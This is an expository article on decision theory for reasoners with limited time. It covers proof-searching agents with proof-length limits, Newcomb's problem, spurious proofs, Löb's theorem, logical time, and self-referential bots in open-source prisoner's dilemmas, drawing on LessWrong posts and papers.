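# Logical Time, Proof-Length Limits and Timeouts in Decision Theory

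## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. Standard versions let the agent be uncertain about facts of the world, such as tomorrow's weather, but assume that it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. No real reasoner has done this. Some questions that bear on a choice take time to work out, such as what a long program will output or whether a mathematical conjecture holds. Others may not be settled before the agent acts. For example, if a second reasoner is trying to predict what the agent will do, its conclusion depends on the agent's choice, so an agent that waits for that conclusion before choosing may wait forever.

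The agent has to act anyway, so it needs a rule for when to stop reasoning and a rule for which of its findings to use. Much of the work on these rules treats reasoning as a search for formal proofs. The natural stopping rule is then a limit on proof length. The agent considers every proof up to that length and then acts on what it has found, so the limit serves as a timeout. Logical time, a looser notion, concerns the order in which conclusions become available to reasoners, which may differ from the order in which events happen. Both ideas developed around a small formal model that contributors to the online forum LessWrong worked out in 2009 and 2010.

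### The world as a program

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked what follows when a decision algorithm returns one output instead of another. Most directly, every program that calls the algorithm as a subroutine receives that output. The choice also has indirect consequences for programs that call a different subroutine, even one written quite differently, if it always gives the same output as the agent's algorithm. Dai proposed treating the physical universe as a program with the agent's algorithm running somewhere inside it. To choose well, the agent works out how this program would run for each output the agent might give. Dai did not specify how the agent works this out, but assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences.

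*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) replaced that subroutine with a search for proofs. The model has two deterministic programs that take no input. `agent()` returns a whole number representing an action, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a number representing the resulting utility. The agent can read the complete source code of both programs, including its own (a program can contain a full copy of its own text through a standard trick called quining). The designer's task is to write `agent()` so that `world()` returns as high a value as possible, for many different worlds and without knowing beforehand which one the agent will face.

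The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced to philosophy. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) gives the now familiar version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes seems to gain $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, but the people who take only the opaque box are the ones who leave with the million.

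Slepnev wrote this as a short program, which amounts to the following:

```
def world():
    prediction = agent()                  # the predictor's calculation
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()                      # the agent's actual move
    return opaque + (1000 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

Output 1 means taking the opaque box alone, and output 2 means taking both boxes. The code calls `agent()` twice, and both calls return the same number because `agent()` is deterministic. The program therefore returns 1,000,000 if the agent's output is 1, and 1,000 if it is 2.

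### The search

The agent needs a formal system for its proofs, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Because one can code programs and their runs as numbers, PA can prove facts about what programs return. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, and a simple program can check whether a given string is a valid proof. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, though some authors count lines. PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers.

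Slepnev's agent then works as follows.

1. Fix a greatest proof length, L.
2. Go through every string of at most L symbols and check whether it is a valid proof.
3. Keep the proofs whose conclusion has the form "`agent()` = A implies `world()` = U", for any action A and any utility U.
4. Output the A that goes with the largest U found.

The search always ends, because only finitely many strings have at most L symbols. If it ends without a usable proof, the agent could return zero or a random action, as Slepnev suggested in the discussion under the post. The number of strings grows exponentially with L, so the procedure is hopeless as practical software, as Slepnev acknowledged. It does avoid the infinite recursion that affects more obvious designs. An agent that tried to predict `world()` by running it would reach the line that calls `agent()`, which would start another run of `world()`,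 and so on without end. The proof-searching agent examines strings of symbols about the two programs and never runs either one.

On Newcomb's problem, the two proofs that matter are easy. If `agent()` returns 1, the prediction is 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000, and the last line adds nothing. This proves "`agent()` = 1 implies `world()` = 1,000,000". If `agent()` returns 2, the opaque box is empty and the last line adds 1,000, which proves "`agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000". Both proofs use only the places where `world()` calls `agent()`, not the code inside `agent()`, so they are short and a modest L is enough to reach them. With these two theorems on its list and none with a higher payoff, the agent outputs 1 and takes one box.

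### Why false premises do no harm

The claim that the search finds nothing better needs an argument, because the agent will in fact return 1, which makes the premise `agent()` = 2 false. In ordinary logic "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, so "`agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000" is true, but so is "`agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000,000,000". If the search found a proof of the second statement, the agent would take both boxes to get the billion and receive only 1,000.

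The soundness of PA rules this out. Let U\* be the largest utility in the agent's list and A\* the action paired with it. PA proves that `agent()` = A\* implies `world()` = U\*, so the implication is true. The agent outputs A\*, so the premise is true as well, and `world()` returns U\*. The list contains the theorem about 1,000,000, so U\* is at least 1,000,000, and the Newcomb program returns that much only when the agent outputs 1. As Slepnev puts it, most of the theorems in the list may have false premises, but the one the agent acts on gives the correct utility because the agent makes its premise true.

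An outside observer can reason this way, but the agent cannot complete the reasoning within its search. To prove that it will return 1, it would have to prove that no further string of at most L symbols is a proof of a higher payoff. Slepnev observed that this amounts to assuming that its own proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency.

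A more direct argument reaches the same conclusion. Suppose there were a proof, comfortably shorter than L, that `agent()` does not return 2. A few more lines would prove "`agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000,000,000", since a refuted premise implies anything. The search would find this proof, so the largest utility in the list would be at least a billion, and by soundness `world()` would have to return it. But `world()` never returns such a number, so no such proof exists below the limit. One does exist above it, because `agent()` halts and a complete record of its run is a PA proof of what it returns. An observer with a larger limit could find that proof and know the agent's choice in advance. The limit therefore both ends the agent's search and prevents the agent from proving what it will decide before it decides.

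This gives a deterministic program a workable sense of "could", which the title of Slepnev's post refers to. The agent has complete information about itself and still compares several actions without running into the contradiction, even though only one of them is logically possible.

The agent is guaranteed to receive at least the highest utility it proved for any action, but it has no matching guarantee about the actions it passes over. One commenter on Slepnev's post illustrated this with a world that returns 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2. Suppose an agent relies on a truthful source of statements instead of proofs, and the source tells it that "output 1 implies utility 1" and "output 2 implies utility 5". The agent picks 2 and receives 5. Both statements were true, the first only because the agent did not output 1. A proof search is safe here as long as it finds the proof that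 output 1 leads to 1,000, since that is then the highest utility it has proved. If that proof is too long for the limit, the agent can be misled by spurious proofs, whose conclusions about an action hold only because the agent will not take it.

### Controlling a program whose output is fixed

It is odd to say that the agent tries to make `world()` return a high value, because the program has no inputs and its code completely fixes its output. That output is a fact of arithmetic, which nothing the agent does can change. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) examines what "control" can mean in such a case.

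Nesov pastes the agent's code in at each call to `agent()`, so that the calls can't be counted as inputs. The result is a single program with no inputs and no identifiable control variable. A second version of Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty this creates. Replace the first line of the program above with `prediction = predictor()`, where `predictor()` is a separate program that always returns the same number as `agent()` but whose code need not resemble it. Now `agent()` appears only once, at the actual move. Someone who looks for the agent's influence only where its name appears will conclude that it controls the move but not the prediction. If the prediction is treated as fixed, taking both boxes is better by 1,000 either way, but an agent that takes both ends up with 1,000 because `predictor()` also returns 2.

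Nesov considered a third version, in which the world program takes the agent's action as an explicit parameter. This version has the same problem, and its notation makes the mistake more tempting. Nesov recommends substituting the agent's code for the parameter, ignoring where it was inserted, and leaving the agent to work out how the output depends on its decision.

Proof search can detect that a program depends on the agent's output even where the program does not call the agent by name. Slepnev conceded that where all the dependence runs through visible calls, the method adds little to a much simpler one, which replaces each call with a constant, runs the program for each constant, and picks the best. The two methods give different answers when the program calls `predictor()`. The simple method does not replace that call, so it recommends taking both boxes. If the proof-searching agent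 can prove that `predictor()` and `agent()` return the same number, it goes on to prove that output 1 implies 1,000,000, and takes one box. When the code calls `agent()` by name, the proofs do not depend on the agent's internal workings, but here the proof has to establish that two different programs agree, which may take many more symbols. If it takes more than L, the search does not find it, and the agent cannot go on to prove that one-boxing yields 1,000,000.

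As for how a choice can matter to a fixed output, Nesov starts from what the agent is in a position to know. That the code determines the output does not mean the agent can infer it. Among the statements it cannot ordinarily infer are those about its own decision, such as "`agent()` = 1", but those it can make true or false as it likes. Consider the pair of implications that the agent proves:

`agent()` = 1 → `world()` = 1,000,000, and `agent()` = 2 → `world()` = 1,000.

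At least one of these implications is vacuous, meaning it is true only because its premise is false, so it carries no information about the world. Which one is vacuous depends on what the agent does. The agent returns 1, which makes the second implication vacuous and the first informative, and the first then fixes the output of `world()` at 1,000,000. Nesov calls a statement of this kind a "moral argument" because its proof justifies the agent in taking a particular action, and calls the whole arrangement ambient control because the agent has influence wherever its decision has logical consequences. The output was 1,000,000 all along because `world()` contains a program that picks the action with the best proved result.

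Whether to call that "control" is partly a matter of taste, but a designer who writes the agent this way gets the million, while one who writes it to hold the prediction fixed gets 1,000.

### What the model leaves out

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, restate the procedure without any limit on proof length. Their version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, checks the available policies in order. It returns the first policy for which PA proves that adopting the policy implies the outcome. If it finds no such proof, it returns the first policy on the list. Without a limit, a failed search would never end, so the procedure needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice and do not expect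 anyone to run the procedure. Slepnev's limit removes the need for the oracle, but the agent then misses anything whose proof is longer than the limit.

Some weaknesses remain whether or not the proof search is limited. The procedure finds a good action only if there is a proof that the action leads to a definite outcome. Such a proof may not exist when the environment involves chance. Soares and Fallenstein add that PA may be too weak when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about this agent.

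The method also fails when one agent applies it to another. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA easily proves that the program does not output "Med", and therefore also proves that if it outputs "Med" the payoff is 3. The procedure may then name "Med" as the program's best option. An agent reasoning about itself avoids this problem because its search cannot find such a refutation of its own options. Slepnev had already warned that the method makes sense of what an agent itself could do, but fails badly if agent A uses it to work out what agent B could do.

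Slepnev also limited the claim to what the discussion calls "fair" problems, where the utility depends only on the number that `agent()` returns. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor responds only to the agent's choice. A world that reads the agent's source code, or counts how many steps it takes to decide, could punish any particular design, so no agent would do well in every world. The restriction is a sensible starting point, but it excludes cases in which the time spent thinking affects the payoff.

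### Proofs about what is provable

If the world contains another reasoner that acts on proofs, the agent's own proofs have to deal with what that reasoner can prove. Levine (2026) sets out the notation for this in *Math for AI safety*. "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement from outside the system that means there is a PA proof of the sentence φ. Since proofs are finite strings, they can be coded as numbers, so a sentence of arithmetic, □φ, can express that some number codes a PA proof of φ. Because □φ belongs to the language of PA, it can appear inside PA's own proofs. The bounded version, □ₖφ, expresses that φ has a proof of length at most k. A finite check settles whether □ₖφ is true, but a search for a proof of any length stops only if it succeeds.

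Löb's theorem concerns the step from "provable" to "true":

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Since PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, but PA proves this implication only when it already proves φ itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's theorem came out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that it is true and unprovable. Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, which could apparently be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb's theorem shows that such a sentence is provable, and so true.

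A program can work like Henkin's sentence. An earlier post, *AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev, 2010), describes a program that searches all proofs up to some enormous fixed length for a proof that the program returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise, and the puzzle is which it returns. Some readers answered 0, reasoning that nothing gets the proof started. In the version with no length limit, where φ is the statement "this program returns 1", PA can verify from the code that if a proof of φ exists, the program will eventually find it and return 1. This is □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and the program finds a proof and returns 1. Slepnev's tentative answer for the version with a limit was also 1, but the argument must then show that the proof is short enough for the program to reach before it stops searching. This requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem, with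 □ₖ in place of □.

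## Logical time: which reasoning comes before which

A proof-searching agent can use only the conclusions it reaches before its limit, and the order in which it reaches them need not match the order of events. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box before the agent chooses, but if it predicts by running the agent's code, the contents of the box depend on the choice. The LessWrong post *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) tries to explain this other ordering, called "logical time", a term coined earlier in a conference call. One conclusion or computation is logically later than another if it depends on the other or can take it into account.

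In the post, abramdemski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition, advises readers not to take it too seriously, and discourages attempts to define it formally, except as part of a formal account of logical causality (which logical facts depend on which). A picture of logical time is a picture of logical causality, and the word "time" adds nothing formal to it. When a reader suggested "functional time" instead, abramdemski preferred the original name because it brings out the paradox that logical truths are timeless, but any system that establishes them has to prove some before others.

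### Earlier and later

A chess player considers moving a bishop, plays the game forward mentally, loses within a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The rules and the moves considered determine how the imagined game goes, even though nobody plays it on a board. The player's real move depends on how that game goes, so the real move is logically later than the imagined game.

A second example in abramdemski's post is Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a passing driver will give a lift only to someone who will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for studying facial expressions, who judges from the traveller's face whether the promise to pay is sincere. He can do this because other people with similar minds have made similar faces and then paid or not paid. In the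 logical-time picture, a fact about how facial expressions relate to behaviour comes much earlier than either person's decision. Ekman uses that fact to predict a choice the traveller will make hours later by the clock.

Both the idea and the name appeared in an earlier post, which abramdemski credits, about where Bayesian probability applies. That post models the world as a network of computations joined by arrows of influence, with the agent as one node. If a path of arrows leads from a fact to the agent, the fact is in the agent's past, and the agent has observed it. If a path leads from the agent to the fact, the fact is in the agent's future, and the agent has some control over it. All other facts are "space-like separated" from the agent, a term from relativity for events too far apart for either to affect the other. One could work these facts out before or after the agent's decision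 without changing anything. The usual arguments for Bayesian probability assume that believing a statement does not affect whether it is true, which fails for some facts in the agent's future. For example, the truth of the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence" depends on the reader's own belief.

To predict an event, an agent must let its conclusion depend on the event, or on whatever fixes the event, so it tries to place itself later in logical time. Two agents trying to predict each other therefore compete to be later, and abramdemski warns that this is not always wise. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst result is that both go straight. Suppose one driver decides to go straight after almost no thought, and the other thinks long enough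 to predict this. The second driver then swerves, knowing that going straight means a crash. The better predictor does worse because the first driver decided early enough for the second to take the decision into account. In a comment under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018), jessicata describes this advantage more generally. If an agent commits to a policy early in logical time, even a predictor with little computing power can know the policy.

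### Time as proof length

In abramdemski's toy model, a theorem prover goes through all the theorems of PA, shortest proofs first, and a statement's time is the length of its shortest proof. In the Newcomb program, "`agent()` = 1 implies `world()` = 1,000,000" has a short proof and comes early. "`agent()` = 1" comes later than roughly L, the agent's proof-length limit, because otherwise the agent would have found a proof of its own choice.

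One can build counterfactuals to match this order. When the agent supposes that it acts differently, it naturally holds fixed every statement with a shorter proof than that of its action, and lets statements with longer proofs vary. Under this rule, the agent controls a predictor only if the prediction comes later in this order than the action.

A single ordering is not enough when the two reasoners use different axioms. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves everything about numbers that PA proves and more, including that PA is sound. Stronger axioms can also make proofs much shorter. For any particular n, PA can prove that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, but the shortest PA proof of this statement gets longer as n grows. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so for any n it needs only that proof and a line applying it. When n is large, the statement therefore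 comes late for a reasoner who uses PA but early for one who uses ZFC.

So logical time in this model has two dimensions, proof length and logical strength, and one reasoner can be later in proof length while the other is later in logical strength. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out what happens in Newcomb's problem. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000 (both boxes, with the opaque one full), then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

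In this setup, the predictor has the stronger logic and the agent has the longer proofs. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to some limit, while the agent uses an oracle to search all PA proofs. Because the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove its outcome with a proof that writes out the whole run. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the best result PA proves for any action is $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both again. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

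With the advantages swapped, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to the limit and the predictor searches all PA proofs. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, the agent does one-box. The converse also holds, because the agent's search is finite and its run can be written out as a PA proof. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box. The agent concludes that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and gets the million.

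Both predictors are accurate, and both predictions depend on what the agent does, but only the second agent can prove this. The first agent can calculate the prediction in full, so it treats the prediction as earlier and settled. This problem is called "agent simulates predictor". According to abramdemski, an agent with the weaker logic cannot recognise the loop it is in, while an onlooker can see that agents who act as if they controlled the predictor would do better.

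The result does not depend on a particular choice of limit. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives the side with stronger axioms a halting oracle, gives the other side an even more powerful oracle, and finds the same two outcomes. It is less clear whether the losing agent makes a mistake. In the discussion of the version with limits, one commenter pointed out that this agent's logic does not prove that the predictor's logic is consistent, so two-boxing is arguably right for it. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing leads to nothing without also proving that it leads to the million.

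### One dimension again, at a price

According to abramdemski, the two dimensions merge if the reasoners assign probabilities instead of searching for proofs. A logical inductor can do this. Levine describes it as pricing arithmetical sentences like stocks while a slow process of deduction reveals which ones are theorems. A logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would conclude. Extra computing time then has much the same effect as extra axioms, so a reasoner that has computed for longer is later in logical time.

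The word "eventually" matters here because logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. But if a powerful agent has settled into a reliable pattern of decisions in a certain kind of situation, a logical inductor that has run for much less time can still have learned the pattern and can forecast the agent well. Any prediction made without running the predicted computation has some chance of being wrong, so the early predictor gives up some accuracy by predicting early. In abramdemski's view, this breaks the loop because the later agent's actual choice always adds a little information, however reliable the prediction.

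The proof model has the same risk, but it is easier to overlook there. A predictor that adopts stronger axioms could be wrong if they are inconsistent. Hardly anyone worries that PA or ZFC is inconsistent, which is why the stronger predictor in the toy model looks infallible.

### Every game as an iterated game

abramdemski's post makes a larger claim, that an agent can use strategies from repeated games even in a game it will play only once. An agent often cannot fully work through the problem it faces, so it looks at similar problems that are small enough to examine. One of them is the same game played by versions of both players who have had less time to think. The agent is logically later than all of these smaller games, so it can treat their outcomes as a history and respond to them as it would to earlier rounds of a repeated game.

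In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard advice for a single round is to defect, and both players end up with 1. In repeated play, a player can use tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. Agents aware of logical time could do the same in a single round by treating the imagined games as earlier rounds, and so cooperate.

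The post has no theorem to this effect, but *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves one for a closely related setup. Before two players act, a device shows them both a simulation of themselves in the same situation. The simulated players first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running each new simulation, in which case the players at that level must act immediately. Only the real players' actions affect the payoffs, but no player can tell whether they are real.

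The deepest simulation starts last and finishes first, so it corresponds to round one, and the real interaction is the final round. If the device runs a simulation with probability p each time it is asked, the chance of exactly k simulations below the real interaction is pᵏ(1 − p). An infinitely repeated game with discount factor p gives its rounds the same weights. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that every pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games, so results about repeated games also apply to the game with simulations.

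With the payoffs above, suppose both players cooperate until they see a defection in some simulation and defect from then on. A player that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, in which case defecting gains 1. It has a 99% chance of being in a simulation, where defecting makes every level above it defect and lowers the real payoff from 2 to 1. Defecting changes the expected payoff by 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the player cooperates.

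This requires the simulations to be nested. If the device shows only one simulation, and the simulated players see none, then anyone watching a simulation knows that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. Kovarik and colleagues show that mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome. Similarly, an agent who treats a one-shot game as iterated has a reason to cooperate only if it takes seriously the possibility that some later reasoner is looking at its choice.

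Repetition also allows bad equilibria, as the folk theorem shows. If players care enough about future rounds, any achievable combination of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. These equilibria include both steady cooperation and near-constant defection. In the simulation game, one player can extort the other, for example by demanding that it accept being defected on whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues answer that players would have to agree to use the device, and so would probably use it only to reach something better for everyone. But if all games are already iterated in logical time, players can't opt out of the repetition or the bad equilibria it allows.

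abramdemski is pessimistic about solving this problem by learning which strategy is best. Following Yoav Shoham and colleagues, abramdemski attributes the difficulty to the fact that learning is hard to separate from teaching: a good player of a repeated game responds to the other player's behaviour and also tries to shape it. Repeating the repeated game doesn't help, since that only makes a longer repeated game. A commenter, migueltorrescosta, asked whether one could learn to play the single round well by playing it many times without remembering earlier games. abramdemski replied by asking how an agent with no memory could learn at all. If the learning method does keep something from earlier games, it can use that strategically. In chicken, it could check whether going straight teaches the other player to swerve and, if so, always go straight.

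Logical inductors also run into this problem. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts a 1997 proof about players who react to each other's past moves to show that inductors of similar strength, playing repeatedly, approach a correlated equilibrium of the single round. In such an equilibrium, players may coordinate on shared signals, as drivers do at traffic lights, and none gains by departing from the pattern. The only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect. The inductors learn from many similar games, but each considers only the payoff of its current decision, and abramdemski calls it paradoxical that this leads to worse results even for that decision. The result is less clear-cut when one inductor is so much stronger that it can simulate the other.

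It is also unclear whether two agents would be playing the same iterated game. The commenter dranorter raised this doubt by retelling the hitchhiker story. The driver has just caught the traveller lying, and the traveller wants a second chance. Repeating the promise is useless because the traveller has just lied, so they have to show that something has changed. In some logically earlier round, a traveller got a lift and did not pay, the driver learned from that, and a later traveller died in the desert. The traveller now has to prove that they come after all of this and have learned from it, and that they will not reason their way out of paying during the drive. With a shared ordering this might be easy, much like proving that one remembers a real event by mentioning a small detail of it. But each agent imagines its own series of simpler games, and dranorter asks when agents would have any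 incentive to make theirs compatible. This problem does not arise in the simulation game of Kovarik and colleagues, because the device shows both players the same history. Neither the post nor its comments propose a substitute for the device.

### Logical time as an order on observations

In 2022 Nesov suggested that existing mathematics could give logical time a precise meaning. The suggestion is a comment under *Against Time in Agent Models* (johnswentworth, 2022), and it uses topology, the branch of mathematics that describes a space by its open sets. A topological space is a set of points with certain subsets singled out as open. The whole space and the empty set are open, and so is any union of open sets and any intersection of finitely many. The specialization preorder compares points as follows:

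x ≤ y if every open set that contains x also contains y.

Nesov interprets each point as a partial observation of a computation and each open set as a proposition that is true at the points it contains, and he takes x ≤ y to mean that y is in the future of x.

A space with three points shows how this works. Suppose the computation is an agent that will return 1 or 2, and the points are three things an observer might see: ⊥ (no output yet), 1 (the agent has returned 1) and 2 (the agent has returned 2). The open sets are {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, the whole space and the empty set. The only open set containing ⊥ is the whole space, which also contains 1 and 2, so ⊥ ≤ 1 and ⊥ ≤ 2. The set {1} contains 1 but not 2, and {2} contains 2 but not 1, so neither 1 nor 2 comes before the other. The order therefore places ⊥ before each output, as an order in time should.

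The open sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are the propositions "the agent has returned 1", "the agent has returned 2" and "the agent has returned something". None of them can become false once it is true. The set {⊥}, "the agent has not returned anything yet", is not open, and it becomes false when the agent returns something. By definition, an open proposition that is true at x is also true at every y later than x. An agent that stores only open propositions therefore never has to retract one as it makes more decisions. Open sets also correspond to properties that an observer can confirm in finite time by watching the computation. If the property does not hold, the observer may wait forever without learning that.

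Nesov complains that discussions of decision theory usually conflate two ways of lacking full information about a computation. One is to have a weaker observation, which is a difference in logical time. An observer at ⊥ sees a stage when the agent has not yet returned anything, so looking more carefully won't reveal the output. The other is to have a weaker proposition, which is a difference in what someone knows at a given logical time. Suppose the agent has returned 1, and someone hears only that it has returned something. The computation is at its later point, but this person knows only {1, 2}, even though {1} is also true.

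Nesov hoped to use this distinction against spurious proofs. An agent would reason at one point, the logical moment of its decision, and use nothing from that point's future. In the three-point space the decision happens at ⊥, where "the agent has returned 1" is not true. An agent held to that point could not start from the fact that it returns 1, infer that it does not return 2, and then prove anything at all about returning 2. This makes the idea attractive, but an actual agent would also need rules for working out what each action leads to, and the comment doesn't include any.

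In reply, abramdemski could follow the definition but not its purpose, and asked which propositions stay true as time advances, how an agent could restrict itself to them without yet knowing which will fail, and why it would want to. abramdemski also asked for a comparison with Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, two other frameworks that reconstruct something like time from more basic terms, and pointed out that a modelling language has to be judged by how well it models what people want to understand. Nesov answered that the definition itself requires the propositions to stay true, and that the benefit is knowledge that remains valid as the agent decides. Nesov admitted to having "just a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study" about how well the language models decision-making.

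The same construction recovers physical time if the points are events in space and time and the open sets are all unions of future light cones. An event's future light cone contains everything that a signal from it could reach. One event is then before another exactly when a signal could get from the first to the second, and two events that no signal could connect have no order.

### Gaps and loops

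Programmers whose software runs on several machines are familiar with missing comparisons of this sort, and johnswentworth's own post is about them. For example, one process changes a database entry from "foo" to "bar" and then updates a stored copy, while a second process reads the entry and writes what it read to the same copy. Each process carries out its own steps in order, but nothing fixes the order of one process's steps relative to the other's. If the second process reads "foo" before the change and writes it after the first process has finished, the copy no longer matches the database.

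A single timeline cannot represent this. The second process's read is not definitely before or after either step of the first process, so a timeline could at best put it at the same moment as both. The first process's two steps would then share a moment, although one definitely follows the other. Representing these steps requires a partial order, in which some pairs have an order and others do not. Programmers draw it as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never lead back to where they began. johnswentworth proposes modelling an agent and its environment as one such graph of small computations, with part of it marked off as the agent. A commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, saw this as the same insight as logical time, reached by a different route. Reality may be less orderly still. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, pointed out that on some computer hardware the results of parallel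 steps do not fit any sequence in which the steps could have happened.

A partial order can leave some pairs unordered, but it can't contain loops, and mutual prediction seems to be one. abramdemski finds a loop in ordinary game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, which amounts to letting each player come after the other. The post leaves open whether logical time can really loop or whether the loop is a flaw in the models.

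The more recent *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) focuses on loops. It orders decisions by the flow of information between them, which it calls strategic time. Two decisions can be related in four ways. If neither agent knows the other's choice, game theorists call the game simultaneous, even if the agents choose at different times. The first agent may be able to respond to the second's choice, or the second to the first's. If each tries to respond to the other, their decisions form a loop. Loops become possible in open-source games, where each player delegates its decision to a program that can read the other programs' code.

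The post disagrees with abramdemski about Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary simultaneous game, players do not respond to each other's actual choices, but neither would have wanted to change its own choice had it known the other's. In a strategic loop, each program has information about the other's output and uses it to pick its own. As a result, two copies of FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent will, cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, although mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of that game.

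If two programs each run the other to see what it does, neither will ever finish. A proof search can succeed where there is a stable loop, one in which the programs' outputs agree with the proofs about them. ContrarianBot, another program in *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, has no such loop with itself. It defects if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. If it could prove that its copy cooperates, both would defect and the proof would be wrong, so a sound search fails and both cooperate. With no limit on proof length, "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself" is therefore true but unprovable in the program's own system. With a limit, a proof exists but is longer than the limit.

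There may also be more than one stable loop. RaifBot, FairBot's mirror image, defects only if it proves that its opponent will defect, and cooperates otherwise. Although it cooperates by default, it defects against its own copy, because it finds a proof of defection for the same reason that FairBot finds a proof of cooperation. So an agent cannot leave prediction to a neutral component and then decide what to do with the answer, because which prediction the component tries to prove can determine what happens. The post suggests giving the component a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. It would return a proof of the best one it can establish, or an error message if it cannot find a proof with the computing power it has.

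## Why an agent cannot wait until every question is settled

An agent that stops reasoning at a limit may miss something it would have found a little later, but it can't avoid this by reasoning until it has proved or refuted every statement that bears on its choice. There are three reasons. Some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. The agent's own action is among the facts it would be waiting for. And even when the agent would eventually find an answer, the delay may do more harm than the answer does good.

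### Statements that no search settles

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a statement φ is true. It goes through the proofs of PA, shortest first, until it finds a proof of φ or of its negation. Gödel showed that PA leaves some statements undecided, and for any of these the search runs forever. Two examples are "PA is consistent" and the statement that ContrarianBot, with no limit on proof length, cooperates with its own copy.

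The agent cannot simply skip the statements that PA never settles, because no program can recognise them all in advance. A program that could tell, for every statement, whether PA ever settles it would let us decide whether any program p halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this. We would run it on the statement "p halts". If PA never settles the statement, p must run forever, because the record of a halting run would be a PA proof that p halts. If PA does settle it, a search will eventually find a proof or refutation, and the result is correct because PA is sound. Stronger axioms settle more statements, but not all of them. For example, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

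If `agent()` and `world()` both halt, a finite calculation settles every statement of the form "`agent()` = A implies `world()` = U", so PA proves or refutes each one. Undecidable statements become a problem for the proof-searching agent when the world contains something that searches without limit, or when the agent itself might never halt. The agent could abandon a question that has stayed open for too long, but it would then need a timeout, which is a rule for how long to wait.

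### The agent's own action

A step-by-step record of the agent's run proves what the agent returns, but that proof is too long for the agent to use. If the agent halts after t steps, the record has more than t symbols. The agent can read at most one symbol per step, so it halts before it can finish reading the record. Raising the proof-length limit doesn't help, because a longer search lengthens the run and therefore the record.

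The argument covers only proofs that trace the run, and a program's output can have a much shorter proof. For example, if a program counts to a billion and then always returns 1, you can prove its output without writing out the counting. Slepnev's program, which searches for a proof that it returns 1, finds one through Löb's theorem. So an agent that waits for a proof of its own action might eventually find one. But such a proof gives it no reason to think the action is good, and an agent that acted on it would be ignoring the payoffs.

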